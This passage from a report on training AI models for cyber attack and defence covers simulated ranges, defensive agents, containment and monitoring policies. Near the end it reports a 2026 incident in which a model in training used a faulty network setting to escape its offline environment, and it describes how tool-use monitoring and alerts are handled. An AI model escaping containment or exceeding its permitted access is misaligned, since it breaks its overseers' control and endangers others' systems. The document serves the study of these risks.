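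Keeping ranges private does not prevent this kind of training, since Cyber-Zero needed no working machines. Keeping them private probably matters more for long intrusions, where an invented transcript is less likely to reproduce how a real network responds, but no published comparison settles this.

Limiting training to defensive subjects may not fully avoid the problem either. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to analyse information about threats, but not to write exploits or carry out intrusions. It still warns that scores on exploit-related tests may rise, because a model that understands vulnerabilities better is also better able to exploit them.

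### The defensive case and the proposed limits

Defenders need realistic attackers to practise against, and they can't practise on a live network. *Ask the Expert* (2026) notes that a defending agent early in training can badly disrupt services for ordinary users. Britain's defence laboratory Dstl funded *CybORG++* (2024), an improved version of CybORG, as part of a project on autonomous defence. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) adds a defender to CyberBattleSim so that attacker and defender can train together.

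Models with attack skills can also find weaknesses before an intruder does. OpenAI had its most capable cyber models attack its own training systems. The models found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched its systems and contributed fixes to open-source software.

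These benefits don't all require attack training. Doppalapudi (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, used a general-purpose model, without training it for the task, to defend simulated networks of three sizes. The attacker succeeded in moving between hosts in only about 1% of steps. Unlike the model, the conventional defender needed new training for each network size. The attacker was an automated program in a simulator, so the result may not hold against a capable language model on real machines.

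Most of the limits developers have announced concern where training takes place. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a faulty network setting to get out of its offline environment, and the company paused frontier training until 1 October. Its models now practise on a stored copy of the web, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI announced the policy two weeks after Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also states that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release.

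OpenAI also monitors how its models use tools during training. Help Net Security reports that when an alert flags a likely serious violation, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Containment protects other people's systems while a model practises, but the model keeps what it has learned. Limits on those skills have to cover both the training material, as Jiang and colleagues' controls on their exploit guides do, and the finished model. Institutes could require developers to delete transcripts of government tests, which pass through the developer's computers whenever it hosts the model. They could also require developers to state whether a model has trained on multi-host ranges and who supplied them. Developers could restrict the most heavily trained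 models to vetted defenders, as OpenAI has done with Astra's full cyber capabilities.
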